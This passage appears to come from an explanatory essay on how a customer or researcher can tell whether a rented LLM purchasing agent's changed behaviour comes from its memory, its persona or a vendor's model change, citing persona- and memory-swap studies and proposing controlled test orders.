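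In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) swapped personas and memories between agents in a simulated social network of 50. Each agent had a fixed persona in its prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. Across twenty pairs, giving an agent another's persona moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, and giving it the other's memory instead moved it slightly further. Swapping both should move it 100%, because the agents share the same weights. The separate effects add up to about 120%, so they must overlap, probably because each agent's persona influences what it writes in its memory. The study measured personality and social behaviour, so the 60% may not apply to choices between cost and safety.

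After a change of model, it also matters which model wrote the notes. Many systems keep an agent's identity outside the weights, and *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes the premise that the model should therefore be replaceable. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tests memory across such a change by giving the new model either the old model's notes or its own. The purchasing company could have both models summarise the same sixty days of orders, then give each summary to the new model separately. If the new model orders more cheap parts with the old model's summary than with its own, the cause is how the old model described the orders.

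### What can an outsider test?

A customer who rents the agent from a vendor usually can't save its weights or read everything in its memory. Where direct inspection fails, Tallam recommends repeating the same set of tasks over time. The customer should start on day 1, because they may not be able to reconstruct a baseline after the vendor has withdrawn the old model.

Comparing the customer's account with a new one helps to show whether a change comes from memory or from the model. Suppose that on day 60 the customer gives the same 200 test orders to both accounts, using new sessions and identical instructions. If the old account chooses the cheap supplier in 40% of orders and the new one does so in 10%, the same rate as on day 1, the old account's memory is the likely cause. If both choose it in 30%, the vendor has probably changed the model or its hidden instructions. The comparison assumes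 that both accounts use the same model, which the customer should ask the vendor to confirm.

The customer can test whether past sessions affect later ones by repeating the earlier discount test on 100 new accounts. This time, the customer shows the discount to a random half and places the later, full-price orders in new sessions. Any systematic difference between the two halves must come from something the agent stored, but a customer who can't edit the memory can't tell whether the agent's own past orders or the old discount caused it.

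An outsider can't run the old weights with the new memory, so they can't complete the table of eight combinations. If the vendor has retrained the model on the customer's own orders, those orders will affect even a new account, and only the vendor can run the control that would separate their effect from that of other training.
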